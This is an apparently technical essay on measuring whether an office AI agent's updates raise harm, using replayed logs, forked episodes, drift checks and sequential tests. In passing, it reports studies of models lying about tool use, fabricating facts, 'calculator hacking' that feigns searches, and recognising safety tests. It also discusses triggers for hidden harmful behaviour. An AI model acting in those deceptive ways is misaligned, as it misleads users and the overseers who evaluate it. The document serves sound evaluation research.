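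Evaluators sort the logged episodes into those that agree with the new rule throughout, those that it would stop, and those that it would change but allow to continue. If an episode agrees throughout, its outcome is already in the log. For a stopped episode, the organisation has to decide in advance how to count the stop, for example as a failed task with no further harm. An episode that continues differently needs new evidence. A gate that lets the agent retry produces many such episodes, because the agent carries on after a refusal and the old log contains no refusals.

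The method relies on three assumptions that researchers can't check from the log. First, the tools, the servers and everything else except the declared change must stay the same. Second, the agent must not behave differently because it has been told about the change. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues told an agent about a gate that ends the episode at a risky command, the gate ended 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 when they didn't tell it. Third, a restored episode must continue as the live one would have.

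The researchers tested two retry gates on a log of 7,200 episodes recorded without a gate. The first gate would have refused a command in 14% of the episodes and the second in 41%. They reran only those episodes from saved states, finalized their predictions, and then compared the predictions with complete live runs of both gates.

| Estimated harm rate | First gate | Second gate |
|---|---|---|
| Range possible from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
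| Log plus runs from saved states | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Complete live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The second gate's estimate adds the harmful episodes from three groups. The gate would never have acted in 4,271 episodes, and 387 of those were harmful. In another 92, it would have acted only at the last step, and harm had already occurred in 23 of them. The runs from saved states added 730 harmful episodes. The total is 1,140 harmful episodes out of 7,200, or 15.8%.

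Two shortcuts gave worse estimates. Ignoring the gates gave 34.5% for each, and treating every refusal as the end of the episode gave the lower end of each range, about four and six points below the live rates. The organisation's rule was to accept a gate if harm was at most 25% and the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the runs from saved states, applying the rule meant accepting the second gate and rejecting the first, as it did with the live runs.

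The method is not accurate enough for a company looking for a half-point change. The live harm rates were 0.8 and 0.7 points higher than predicted (before rounding). The researchers count these as matches because both gaps fall within the 1.5-point margin they set in advance. But live harm was also slightly higher in their two other comparisons, and for both gates the 90% confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. If restored runs are a little safer than uninterrupted ones and only the July version gets restored, the company could miss a real rise. The gaps were only 3% to 4% of the harm rate, so the error in points may be much smaller for a harm that occurs in 2% of episodes.

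The company can reduce this risk by also restoring the January version at the same step and comparing the two restored runs. The January version should first repeat its recorded action. The fork exists only because the two versions chose different actions there, and if the January version chose again, it would sometimes pick the other version's action and remove that difference. The restored January run is the same kind of placebo that ReplayRCA uses.

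Starting from the right state can matter more than any of these details. In another experiment, a second agent took over a first agent's workspace and caused harm in 11.5% of runs. When the researchers tested the second agent in a clean workspace, the rate was 17.8%, but in a saved copy of the first agent's workspace it was just under 12%.

### Running only a sample of the forks

If too many episodes diverge to run them all, the company can run a random sample and use it to bound the harm rate in the rest. Suppose the July version matches the January record throughout 3,600 of 10,000 episodes, and 72 of those contain harmful disclosures. The other 6,400 are unresolved, so the company knows only that July's harm rate is between 0.7% and 64.7%. It then runs 1,000 of the 6,400, chosen at random, and finds harmful disclosures in 28. At that rate of 2.8%, about 179 of the 6,400 would contain one.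 Adding the 72 gives an estimated overall harm rate of 2.5%.

*AGENT-RISK* also gives an upper bound, the largest number of harmful episodes among the 6,400 that could plausibly have produced only 28 in the sample. With 95% confidence, that number is about 240, so July's harm rate over the 10,000 episodes is at most about 3.1%. A bound for future episodes would be slightly higher, because these 10,000 are a sample too. The calculation assumes that the company picks the 1,000 episodes at random. If it picked the most alarming-looking ones, the estimate would be too high.

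Sampling doesn't make a small effect easier to detect. The earlier calculation required 4,700 pairs with a noise floor of 1%. If 36% of pairs never diverge, the company can get the same precision from about 3,000 live continuations, because the pairs that never diverge add no noise. The saving is no larger than the share of episodes that agree, and that share falls as episodes get longer. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues allowed up to 40 steps in another log, the share that agreed with a retry gate fell from 77% after one step to 57% at the end. Without further runs, the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

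More runs can't correct errors in restoration. If restoring an episode changes its probability of harm by up to γ, the overall harm rate can be wrong by up to γ times the share of unresolved episodes. With 64% of episodes unresolved and a γ of 1 percentage point, the error could reach 0.64 points, more than the office agent's whole effect. The researchers prove that if this possible error is at least as large as the gap between the true harm rate and the limit an organisation wants to certify, no number of restored runs can reliably show that the agent is below the limit.

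The runs from saved states took 15% as many model calls as testing both gates live, or 66% if the calls that produced the original log are included. The saved states took up 441 gigabytes, although a more selective rule for which states to save would have needed only 173.

A gate changes few episodes, but a new model may change most of them. When the researchers gave a larger model the inputs and random seeds from 99 logged episodes, it reproduced none of them, while the original model reproduced all 99. Changing only the server's calculation code left two matches, and changing only the numerical precision left one. These tests required identical output, which is stricter than the company needs, because the July version can word its reasoning differently and still make the same tool calls.

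The office agent's position between these extremes depends on how often its notes change its actions. The company can find this out by running the July version on a few hundred recorded episodes and stopping each run at the first tool call that differs from the recording. If most runs diverge within a few steps, forking saves little, and the company may as well run both versions live from the start.

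## When the world has changed since the log was made

Two live runs of the same episode can still mislead if the environment no longer behaves as it did when the employee made the request. *Environment drift* is change in tools, data, websites or users between the recording of an episode and its replay. If the company compares its versions in August, the oldest episodes in its log are seven months old.

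### What drifts

Web pages change most visibly. A supplier's page that listed an order as late in January may now list it as delivered, or may no longer exist. Graders can depend on web pages too. Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) mention in *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* that website changes broke some of the automatic checks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. Databases grow, so a search for overdue orders that returned three results in January may return 40 in August. An agent that installs a software package during a task usually gets today's version.

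Passwords and login tokens expire, and an agent may read their expiry times, as in AppWorld. The correct answer to a request such as "Which orders are due this week?" also depends on the date. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into such problems with a method that trains coding agents by forking earlier runs and trying other actions. Before using a task, they ran its known correct solution three times and rejected the task if the results differed. This removed 166 tasks (6.8%) from one collection. The usual causes were time zones and programs that handle their data in an arbitrary order.

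A colleague who answered the agent's question in January may have left the company by the time of the replay, and employees may send harder requests once they learn what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this adaptation as a major concern for replay.

If the mix of tasks has changed, each pair is still a fair comparison, but the average no longer represents the agent's current work. If the update raises the harm rate by 0.2 points on routine requests and 3.2 points on personnel requests, the overall effect is 0.5 points when a tenth of the work concerns personnel and 0.8 points when a fifth does. Weighting the results by today's mix corrects this.

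### When drift cancels and when it misleads

The table shows how three kinds of drift would affect the office agent's comparison, starting from the earlier example with a noise floor of 1%.

| Drift | January version | July version | Measured effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 4,700 |
| Same for both versions | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 4,700 |
| Random from run to run | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.5 points | 7,800 |
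| January version only | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 points | No number is enough |

In the second row, a shared price list has disappeared, and in one episode out of 200 both versions forward an old email that contains another client's prices. These extra disclosures occur in the same episodes for both versions, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. They cancel only if the drift adds the same number of points to both rates. If a new warning stopped a fifth of all disclosures, the rates would be 1.6% and 2.0%, and the effect would shrink to 0.4 points.

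In the third row, the price list is sometimes unavailable, and this leads to a disclosure in 0.5% of runs, independently for each version. The average effect stays the same, but the noise floor rises to about 2%.

The last row is dangerous because it can hide a real effect. In April the mail program renamed the command for replying with only the latest message. The July version has a note with the new name. The January version tries the old name, gets an error and sometimes attaches the whole thread instead. If 10% of episodes need the command and the error causes a disclosure in 5% of those, January's harm rate rises by 0.5 percentage points and the measured effect disappears. Running more episodes would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be close to zero.

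Zero is the right answer if the company wants to know which version is safer with today's mail program, but not if it wants to know whether six months of learning made the agent less careful. Restoring the old mail program doesn't fix this, because the July version's note refers to a command that the old program doesn't have. The company can run both versions of the agent with both mail programs. If the effect differs between the programs, part of it comes from familiarity with the interface, and the company should report both figures.

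### OpenAI's test of replay against real use

The deployment-simulation study by Williams and colleagues appears to be the largest test of whether replay predicts real behaviour. Its 1.3 million conversations come from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the main results cover ordinary chat rather than office work.

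In the study, replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), all involving disallowed content such as hate or harassment. This counts only cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Across all 20 categories, including dishonest behaviour such as lying about tools, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of these larger changes. When smaller changes in disallowed content are included, it was right in 20 of 27 cases.

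The researchers also registered a harder test in advance, which asked whether replay predicts GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that nothing has changed since GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast p against the K cases found in N real replies:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score means the forecast made the real count less surprising. Replay did not have a better average score than the simple guess (p = 0.66).

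Three common misbehaviours dominate that average. Replay predicted lying about tools very well, forecasting 198 cases per 100,000 replies when the rate rose from 65 to 207. But it forecast 127 cases of fabricated facts when the actual rate was 322, and the old rate of 268 was a much better guess. It also missed badly on calculator hacking. Replay generally helped when behaviour changed a lot. It beat the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the 9 with small ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the replay set-up, which matters most when there is little real change to predict.

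The team registered the first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone looked at the real rates. They later found that someone had entered the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, which had made the simple guess look worse than it was.

Models can often recognise safety tests, but replay avoided this problem. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the episodes from each traditional test.

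### Separating the replay set-up from old conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't match real use or because people now ask different things. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / real rate = (replay on old conversations / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / real rate)

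The first ratio measures the effect of changing only the conversations, and the second measures the effect of changing only the environment. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations double the predicted rate and the replay set-up halves it, the forecast will be right by luck.

According to OpenAI, the median forecast in the whole study was off by a factor of 1.5, but a few were off by a factor of around ten or more. With a perfect set-up, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

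The forecast was furthest off for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. The conversations can account for a factor of at most 2.5, so the set-up must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from what they use to serve users. They have since corrected this.

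The age of the conversations still matters. A single model's rates often varied more from week to week than between successive models, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of that. Replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, produced forecasts that were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so age may not fully explain the larger error.

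### Why both versions need a replay

The rates of harassment for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 show what can happen when a company compares an old log with a new replay.

| Comparison | GPT-5.1, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, per 100,000 replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of both | 70.4 | 56.0 | −20% |
| Replay of both | 34.2 | 29.2 | −15% |
| Real use of GPT-5.1, replay of GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 29.2 | −59% |

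The replay set-up roughly halved the harassment rate of both models, so comparing one replay with the other gave nearly the right relative change. A mixed comparison, between the old model's rate in real use and the new model's rate in replay, made the improvement look three times as large as it was. For calculator hacking, a mixed comparison would have shown a fall of about 85% from GPT-5.2's real rate, even though the rate in real use more than tripled.

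I chose the harassment example because it is clearer than the study's other results. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, the mixed method gets the direction right 20 times, as often as comparing two replays does. Many of these misbehaviours occur in only about ten replies per 100,000, so chance affects both methods a lot. The reason to replay both versions is to avoid the large errors. The set-up can change behaviour by a factor of eight, and the company can't know in advance which harms it will affect.

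If the replay set-up scales both versions' rates by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same but the difference in percentage points changes. If the office agent's replay also halved every rate, the company would measure 1.0% and 1.25%, a difference of 0.25 points. With the noise floor halved too, the company would need about 9,400 pairs instead of 4,700.

### Simulated tools

Restoring an agent's environment is harder than restoring a chat, because an agent may call hundreds of tools whose state has since changed. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could also cause the harm the company wants to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 episodes in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent built on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was the new version, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

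To measure realism, they showed another GPT-5.4-based judge the start of an episode followed by two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original episode, so that it could repeat the recorded reply to an identical call and adapt it for a similar one
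- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands that didn't need a network
- a searchable database of tool calls and replies from other episodes
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

Each kind helped on its own, and all four together raised the share to 49.5%, almost the 50% that guessing would give.

That result is impressive, but the judge tested whether an ending looked real, not whether it was correct. A simulated email thread can look ordinary but leave out the other client's prices, so the agent has no chance to disclose them. The better evidence is that GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI) when it replayed its own episodes with simulated tools.

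The first kind of help could favour one version, because the original episode shows only what the January version did. The simulator can copy the real replies when the January version repeats its recorded actions, but it has to invent more replies when the July version takes a different path. Williams and colleagues note that the original episode is less useful in that case, but they don't test whether this biases the comparison.

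A simulator that omits details could hide most of a real change in behaviour. Suppose it leaves out the sensitive detail in half of the runs that depart from the record, and that 40% of July's runs depart but only 10% of January's do. If risky episodes are as likely to depart as others, July's measured harm rate falls from 2.5% to 2.0%, and January's falls from 2.0% to 1.9%. The measured difference is then 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. The simulator could also exaggerate the change, for example if it tends to answer unfamiliar calls with errors that provoke careless behaviour.

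An experiment by Ding and colleagues shows a similar bias in tests of code. They built a store of software packages that contained what each task's reference solution needed, then tested other solutions offline. The reference solutions passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of 15 solutions that the benchmark had already accepted failed because they used other packages or versions. All six passed once the store included the packages they needed. (The researchers picked tasks where they expected trouble, so the 6 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how common this is.)

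The company can check for this bias by recording each episode twice, once with each version, and replaying both versions against each recording. If the July version looks safer against the January version's recordings than against its own, the simulator is affecting the result.

### Re-running the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests

Ding and colleagues also measured drift in the records of a self-improving agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each new version on software repairs and keeps the results in an archive, which holds 6,006 results from 245 versions. The researchers re-ran 1,929 of these tests on the stored repairs without calling the model again, so any difference had to come from the testing.

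They ran each test three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor, to see whether a busy machine changes the results. In follow-up experiments, they repeated everything on a second machine and then used newly built containers. (A container is a packaged copy of a program together with the software it needs.)

| What they compared | Results that differed, out of 1,929 |
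|---|---|
| Three identical runs | 2 |
| Most common result with four processors and with a quarter of one | 2 (the same two) |
| Archived result and most common result today | 23 |
| Original and rebuilt containers | 16 |

The tests were very stable when repeated, but 1.2% of the archived results no longer held. The 23 changed results came from only four tasks, and each one differed from the archive in all six runs. A same-version control compares two runs made under today's conditions, so it would have shown almost no noise and missed the drift.

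Seven of the 23 changed because someone had revised the list of tests that a repair must pass. Nine needed a web address that the researchers' isolated containers couldn't reach. The last seven, all on one task, remain unexplained. They passed in all 42 runs on the first machine and failed in all 42 on the second, with database errors like those in the archive. The apparent change over time may have been a difference between machines.

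None of this changed which version was best or how the three variants of the system ranked. The best version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, so 13 results would have had to change to bring them level. The ranking of the top two variants was less secure, since seven unfavourable changes could have produced a tie. But the drift did not affect the second-ranked variant, and the changes to the top two versions cancelled out. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking survived partly because of which results happened to drift.

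The office agent's effect is a difference of only about 24 disclosures in 4,700 pairs, while drift at the same rate of 1.2% would affect about 56 episodes. If the company compared July's replays with January's log, drift could hide the effect or double it.

### What averaging can and can't remove

Running an episode several times and averaging the results helps with random disturbances. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li and colleagues tested this by deliberately disturbing their replays. Their method trains an agent by comparing what it did with what happens when a replay forks to a different action. They replaced the outputs of some replayed steps with outputs from earlier reruns of those steps, then measured how many of 500 software problems the trained agent solved. For comparison, an agent trained without forks solved 33.4%.

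| Replayed steps disturbed | Solved, one alternative run | Solved, average of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.2% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 35.4% |

Averaging two runs helped at every level of disturbance, but most of the gain also appeared without disturbance. At the 10% level, averaging recovered only about 0.2 points of the loss. Each figure comes from a single training run, and results in the paper's longer experiments varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs. The table is therefore weak evidence on its own.

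The disturbances were also roughly symmetric, raising some results and lowering others. Li and colleagues point out that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift, but they didn't add one to their replays. The arithmetic makes the point without an experiment. If drift shifts each result by β on average and adds random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error of an average of K runs is

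β² + σ²/K

More runs shrink the second term and leave the first untouched.

Suppose the office agent's update had no effect, but drift added 0.3 points to July's harm rate only. With 4,700 pairs and a 1% noise floor, the company would wrongly report a rise about 44% of the time. With 20,000 pairs, that would increase to about 96%.

### How to limit drift and check for it

The company can keep much of the environment unchanged by running it in containers, with a saved copy of the mailbox and the software packages. It should identify each container by a hash of its contents, because the same name can later refer to a different container. For all 200 tasks that Ding and colleagues used, the maintainers had replaced the containers published under the name "latest" in August 2026.

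For web pages, Li and colleagues record each request and its reply, and drop a task if a later request has no match. That works for choosing training tasks, but it would bias a comparison of versions, because the episodes in which the July version requests something new are the ones where its behaviour has changed. The company needs to keep those episodes and restore enough of the environment to answer the new requests. The three-run filter doesn't solve the problem either, because it finds tests whose results vary from run to run, and all 23 drifted results in the Darwin Gödel Machine archive were the same every time.

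A frozen clock keeps phrases like "this week" meaningful. But if the clock shows 14 January, the July version's notes from May and June seem to come from the future. The company would do better to replay recent episodes, such as August's requests, because both versions' notes were written before then and the environment has had little time to change. The January version will still be unfamiliar with anything introduced since it was frozen, such as the renamed mail command.

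When an episode must use live websites, the company should run the two versions close together and in random order, as in the same-version control, so that a website change is unlikely to affect only one of them. Ding and colleagues mixed the order of their test conditions this way in another experiment in the same paper.

Finally, the company can test for drift with an agent that hasn't changed, by replaying the January version on its own January episodes and comparing the results with the log. Comparing harm rates alone requires many replays, since finding a drift of half a point takes as many pairs as finding an effect of that size. Repeating the recorded tool calls in the restored environment and comparing the replies is much easier, because it doesn't require running a model. If 3% of the replies have changed, a random sample of 100 calls will include at least one of them about 95% of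 the time.

To check whether the drift affects one version more than the other, the company can count how often each version's tool calls fail during the main comparison. Repeating old calls won't show this. In the example of the renamed mail command, the January version would get an error in about 50 of 500 episodes and the July version in hardly any. The company would see the problem long before it had enough episodes to measure a difference in disclosures.

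## Following an agent over months

Comparing the January and July versions reveals the rise in disclosures only after they have gone on for months. The office agent saves new notes every day, so the company could find the rise sooner by freezing a version every week and comparing it with an earlier one. It would then have to choose which earlier version to use and deal with the false alarms that dozens of tests produce.

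### Last week's version or a fixed early one

Suppose the harm rate starts at 2.0% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a week. That is one extra disclosure in 2,000 episodes after a week, and a rise of 1.3 points after 26 weeks. If the share of discordant pairs stayed the same, detecting an effect 26 times as large would take 1/676 (1/26²) as many pairs. The actual reduction is smaller because the drift makes more pairs discordant. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula with a noise floor of 1%.

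| Age of the reference version | Effect | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.05 points | 330,000 |
| 4 weeks | 0.2 points | 23,500 |
| 13 weeks | 0.65 points | 3,100 |
| 26 weeks | 1.3 points | 1,100 |

A company that compared each version only with the previous week's could approve all 26 versions while disclosures rose by about two thirds. Adding up the weekly estimates doesn't help much, because their errors accumulate. With 1,000 new pairs a week, the sum of 26 estimates has a standard error of about 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 points for one direct comparison across the whole period using 1,000 pairs.

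Medical software has a similar problem. If a regulator lets each new version be slightly worse than the last approved one, the small losses can accumulate. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Feng, Emerson and Simon for this effect, known as "bio-creep". A rule that tolerated a rise of 0.1 points a week could let the office agent's harm rate climb by 2.6 points in 26 weeks.

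A fixed early version avoids this, but as the two versions' notes grow apart, their runs diverge sooner and the shared random draws cancel less of the noise. If chance makes 3% of pairs discordant instead of 1%, the comparison after 26 weeks takes about 2,000 pairs instead of 1,100. The early version's episodes also become outdated, and on newer ones it may have trouble with tools that have changed, as with the renamed mail command.

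The company should use both references. A weekly comparison with last week's version, on 1,000 pairs, would detect a sudden jump of about 1.4 points and show which week it happened. This would catch a collapse like that of the customer-service agent that learned to grant refunds. A monthly comparison with a fixed version would catch slow drift.

After about six months, the company can replace the fixed version with a newer one. It should first run both on the same episodes and add the difference between them to a running total. Otherwise, the measurement would leave out any drift from before the replacement.

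### Why weekly tests produce false alarms

If the agent hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level has a 95% chance of raising no alarm. The chance that 26 independent tests all raise no alarm is 0.95²⁶, or 26%, so the company has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in half a year.

*Error spending* keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5% by dividing that 5% among the tests. This works even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. With 26 equal shares, each test gets 0.19%, and the company needs about twice as many pairs per test, or about 9,300 instead of 4,700 for the effect of 0.5 points.

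Equal shares only work if the company knows the number of tests in advance. For a series with no planned end, Wu and colleagues suggest giving test number k a share of

5% / [k(k + 1)]

Successive tests get shares of 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The disadvantage is that later tests get very little. The 26th gets 0.007%, so it needs about three times as many pairs as an ordinary test at the 5% level.

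Wu and colleagues calculated how this affects power in a simulated example with at most 512 observations per test. Their test detected a weak improvement 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level used for the tenth test. A better test would have detected it more often, but no test could have done so more than 14.6% of the time at that level with so few observations.

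### A test the company can stop at any time

People also tend to look at results before a test is finished and stop when the numbers seem alarming. In an ordinary test, each extra look increases the chance of a false alarm. An *anytime-valid* test keeps that chance below a preset limit however often someone looks.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a test of this kind, based on imaginary bets, to decide whether an agent should keep a change to itself. The test works equally well for detecting harm if the bets are reversed. The company starts with a wealth of 1 and, for each discordant pair, bets half its current wealth that the newer version is the harmful one. Its wealth grows by half if the bet is right and halves if it is wrong. Pairs in which the versions agree leave its wealth unchanged. The company raises the alarm if its wealth reaches 20.

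| Discordant pairs | Harmful version | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Newer | 2.25 |
| 3 | Older | 1.13 |
| 4 to 7 | Newer | 5.70 |
| 8 | Older | 2.85 |
| 9 to 13 | Newer | 21.6 |

In this example, the alarm comes after 13 discordant pairs, 11 against the newer version and two against the older one. If the versions are equally harmful, every bet is fair, so the average wealth stays at 1. Because wealth can't go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, no matter when the company checks the results or stops the test.

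The freedom to stop at any time makes the test less sensitive. Even if all the discordant pairs go against the newer version, it takes eight of them to trigger the alarm, while an ordinary test for a rise in harm would need five. Kotawala found that a similar precaution roughly doubled the threshold for declaring one language model better than another.

The size of the bet matters too. If the company bets half its wealth on each discordant pair, its wealth grows in the long run only if the newer version is the harmful one in more than 63% of those pairs. In the earlier example, one week of drift makes that share about 52%, so the company would tend to lose its wealth even though the agent is getting worse. Wu and colleagues had this problem in one of their experiments, where a fixed bet of 20% was too large for the weaker improvements. In another, they split the starting wealth among four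 bet sizes between 10% and 75%. The company can do the same, as long as it chooses the bet sizes before it sees the results.

If the company tests against a fixed reference, it can also carry its wealth over from week to week, provided it uses new episodes each time. The 5% limit on false alarms then covers the whole series. With 1,000 pairs a week, a bet of a quarter and a 1% noise floor, a drift of 0.05 points a week would typically trigger the alarm by about week 11, when the effect is roughly half a point. Luck could easily shift that by several weeks. If the agent improves at first, the company loses wealth and takes longer to notice a later decline.

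### What a quiet result allows the company to claim

Suppose one month's comparison covers 1,000 pairs. Only the newer version is harmful in eight, and only the older one in seven. The difference is far from significant, but that doesn't show that the newer version is as safe as the older one. The estimated rise is 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.39, so the 95% upper limit is

0.1 + 1.645 × 0.39 = 0.74 points

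The data are therefore compatible with a rise larger than the total change between January and July. The company should report the limit of 0.74 instead of writing "no significant change". If it wants all 26 weekly limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, it has to widen each one, which raises this one to about 1.2.

If the newer version discloses nothing in 1,000 episodes, its harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Wu and colleagues note that their own result of zero errors in 2,000 simulated runs is likewise compatible with an error rate of about 0.19%.

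To call a version acceptable, the company should decide in advance how large a rise it will tolerate, much as Zhao and colleagues set a limit on harm in *AGENT-RISK*. It should then check that the upper limit of the estimated rise is below that tolerance. Suppose the office agent's company tolerates a rise of 0.3 points. If the true rise is zero and the noise floor is 1%, the company needs about 6,900 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 0.3 points. With fewer pairs, it may have to delay a safe version.

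### Rare triggers

Some harms need a *trigger*, a feature of the episode that sets off the behaviour. Suppose the July version has learned a note that causes harm only when two competing clients appear in the same thread. Such threads occur in one episode in 1,000, and in half of those episodes the agent discloses something it shouldn't. The harm rate over all episodes rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

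The exact McNemar test requires six discordant pairs. Even without noise, the company would need about 15,800 randomly chosen pairs, enough to produce about 7.9 discordant pairs on average, for an 80% chance of getting those six. With a 1% noise floor, it would need 330,000 pairs, the same as for one week of drift.

If the company knows what the trigger is, it can select episodes so that one in ten contains it. It then needs only about 158 noise-free pairs, of which about 16 involve competing clients. Finding those 16 means searching a log of around 16,000 episodes, but searching for two client names takes far less compute than replaying an agent.

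The company must then reweight the results. Trigger episodes make up 10% of the sample but only 0.1% of real work, so each one gets a weight of 0.01. The other episodes each get a weight of 1.11. Reweighting reduces the raw difference of five percentage points to the correct 0.05. The company can't learn much about ordinary work from only 142 ordinary pairs, so it still needs its weekly random sample.

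The hard part is guessing the trigger. The agent's new notes are a good place to start, because the agent often writes down when a note applies. For each new note, the company can search the log for matching episodes and replay more of them. It should select these episodes by the request, not by what the agent did, for the reasons given earlier.

If a trigger occurs in one episode per 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of missing it. If the trigger never appears in the log, perhaps because no client has ever gone bankrupt, both versions may behave identically in every pair, and more replays won't help. The company can write artificial episodes about a bankruptcy, which would show how the agent behaves but not how often bankruptcies will happen.

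### Acceptance tests for agents that change themselves

The company can use the same comparisons to decide whether a change should take effect. Many self-improving agents keep any change that raises their score on a small test set. ZayxShawn examined this rule with small Qwen models that answered school maths problems. In each round, another model suggested an edit to the prompt, and the agent kept the edit if its score on 40 problems rose.

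When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. On 120 withheld problems, 72% to 100% of these edits brought no gain, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. With the betting test, agents accepted fewer than one edit per run on average. In a separate experiment with a harmful instruction planted in the prompt, the betting test still accepted the edit that removed the instruction.

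An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, so most of the benefit came from demanding evidence rather than the betting. The experiments used only three to five runs per setting. ZayxShawn points out that the 5% limit applies to each decision, not to the whole run, so 100 useless edits could still lead to about five false acceptances.

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of wrongly accepting any change over the whole run. They start from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, and replace the proof with a statistical test. In one experiment, a program adjusted its own settings for a set of calculus problems over 40 rounds. When it accepted every change that looked better on eight problems, 76.5% of the 2,000 runs included at least one change that brought no improvement. With the test, no runs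 did, and the program solved slightly more problems, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also accepted no useless changes and took slightly fewer evaluations than the whole-run test, so this experiment doesn't show that the stricter limit is worthwhile.

The extra evaluations can take too long to be practical. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designed a software-repair agent that tests its own edits against a fixed error budget, but left this test out of the live experiments for this reason. Sengupta also leaves open whether the statistical guarantees hold when an agent helps to produce the data used to evaluate it. The theorems assume that the data come from elsewhere. Their conclusions may still be true without that assumption, but nobody has proved them.

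A change can also help with some tasks and hurt others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a change is still safe to adopt. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change to its prompts or tools fixes a quarter of those failures, adding 5 points to its overall success rate. If success on the other 80% of tasks falls by at most 3 points on average, the overall rate loses at most 2.4 points, so the agent gains at least 2.6. Cai and colleagues also show that as the agent improves, the remaining gains become too small to distinguish from measurement error without many more evaluations.

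Their condition concerns an average reward, so better task performance could outweigh a rise in disclosures. The company therefore needs a separate test for harm, with a different burden of proof. If it only blocked changes that it could prove harmful, nearly every small increase would get through. Requiring an upper limit below 0.3 points is safer, but each test takes 6,900 pairs, so the company can't test every note separately. It could instead hold back each week's new notes, test them together and release them only if the whole set passes.

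### How ReForge accepts or rejects revisions

*ReForge*, the video-streaming study mentioned earlier, uses replay as an acceptance test. A video player chooses a picture quality for every few seconds of video. ReForge keeps five existing programs that make this choice, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, writes the rules for when to use each one. The model can revise the rules each time the player runs on a new type of network.

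The system records 16 episodes on the new network. It replays each one 512 times with different random delays and gives the language model the average results. The model writes new rules, and the system compares them with the current rules on the same episodes with the same delays. A revision has to raise the average quality score over all networks by at least 0.01. Its score on each network also has to be no more than 0.01 below the best that any deployed rules have achieved there.

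Pairing makes such a small margin possible because it removes most of the variation between random seeds. Even over 8,192 episodes, a single program's average score varied by 0.026 between seeds.

Over three repetitions, the system accepted 12 of 40 revisions. The average score on test recordings that the language model never saw rose from 1.43 to 1.79, while the score on the five original networks barely changed, from 1.583 to 1.581. For comparison, the researchers retrained a small neural network to choose among the programs. All 24 retrained versions did better on the newest network but worse on at least one of the original five, and the acceptance test rejected them all. Without the test, the neural network's score on the original networks fell from 1.548 to 1.436.

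Comparing each revision with the best earlier score prevents slow decline, but the office agent's company should be careful with this method because the best score may be partly luck. Suppose the company measures 26 equally safe versions on 5,000 new episodes each. If the true harm rate is 2.0%, the luckiest version will probably score about 1.6%, and every later version will look worse. The company can avoid this by rerunning the apparent best version on new episodes before using it as a reference.

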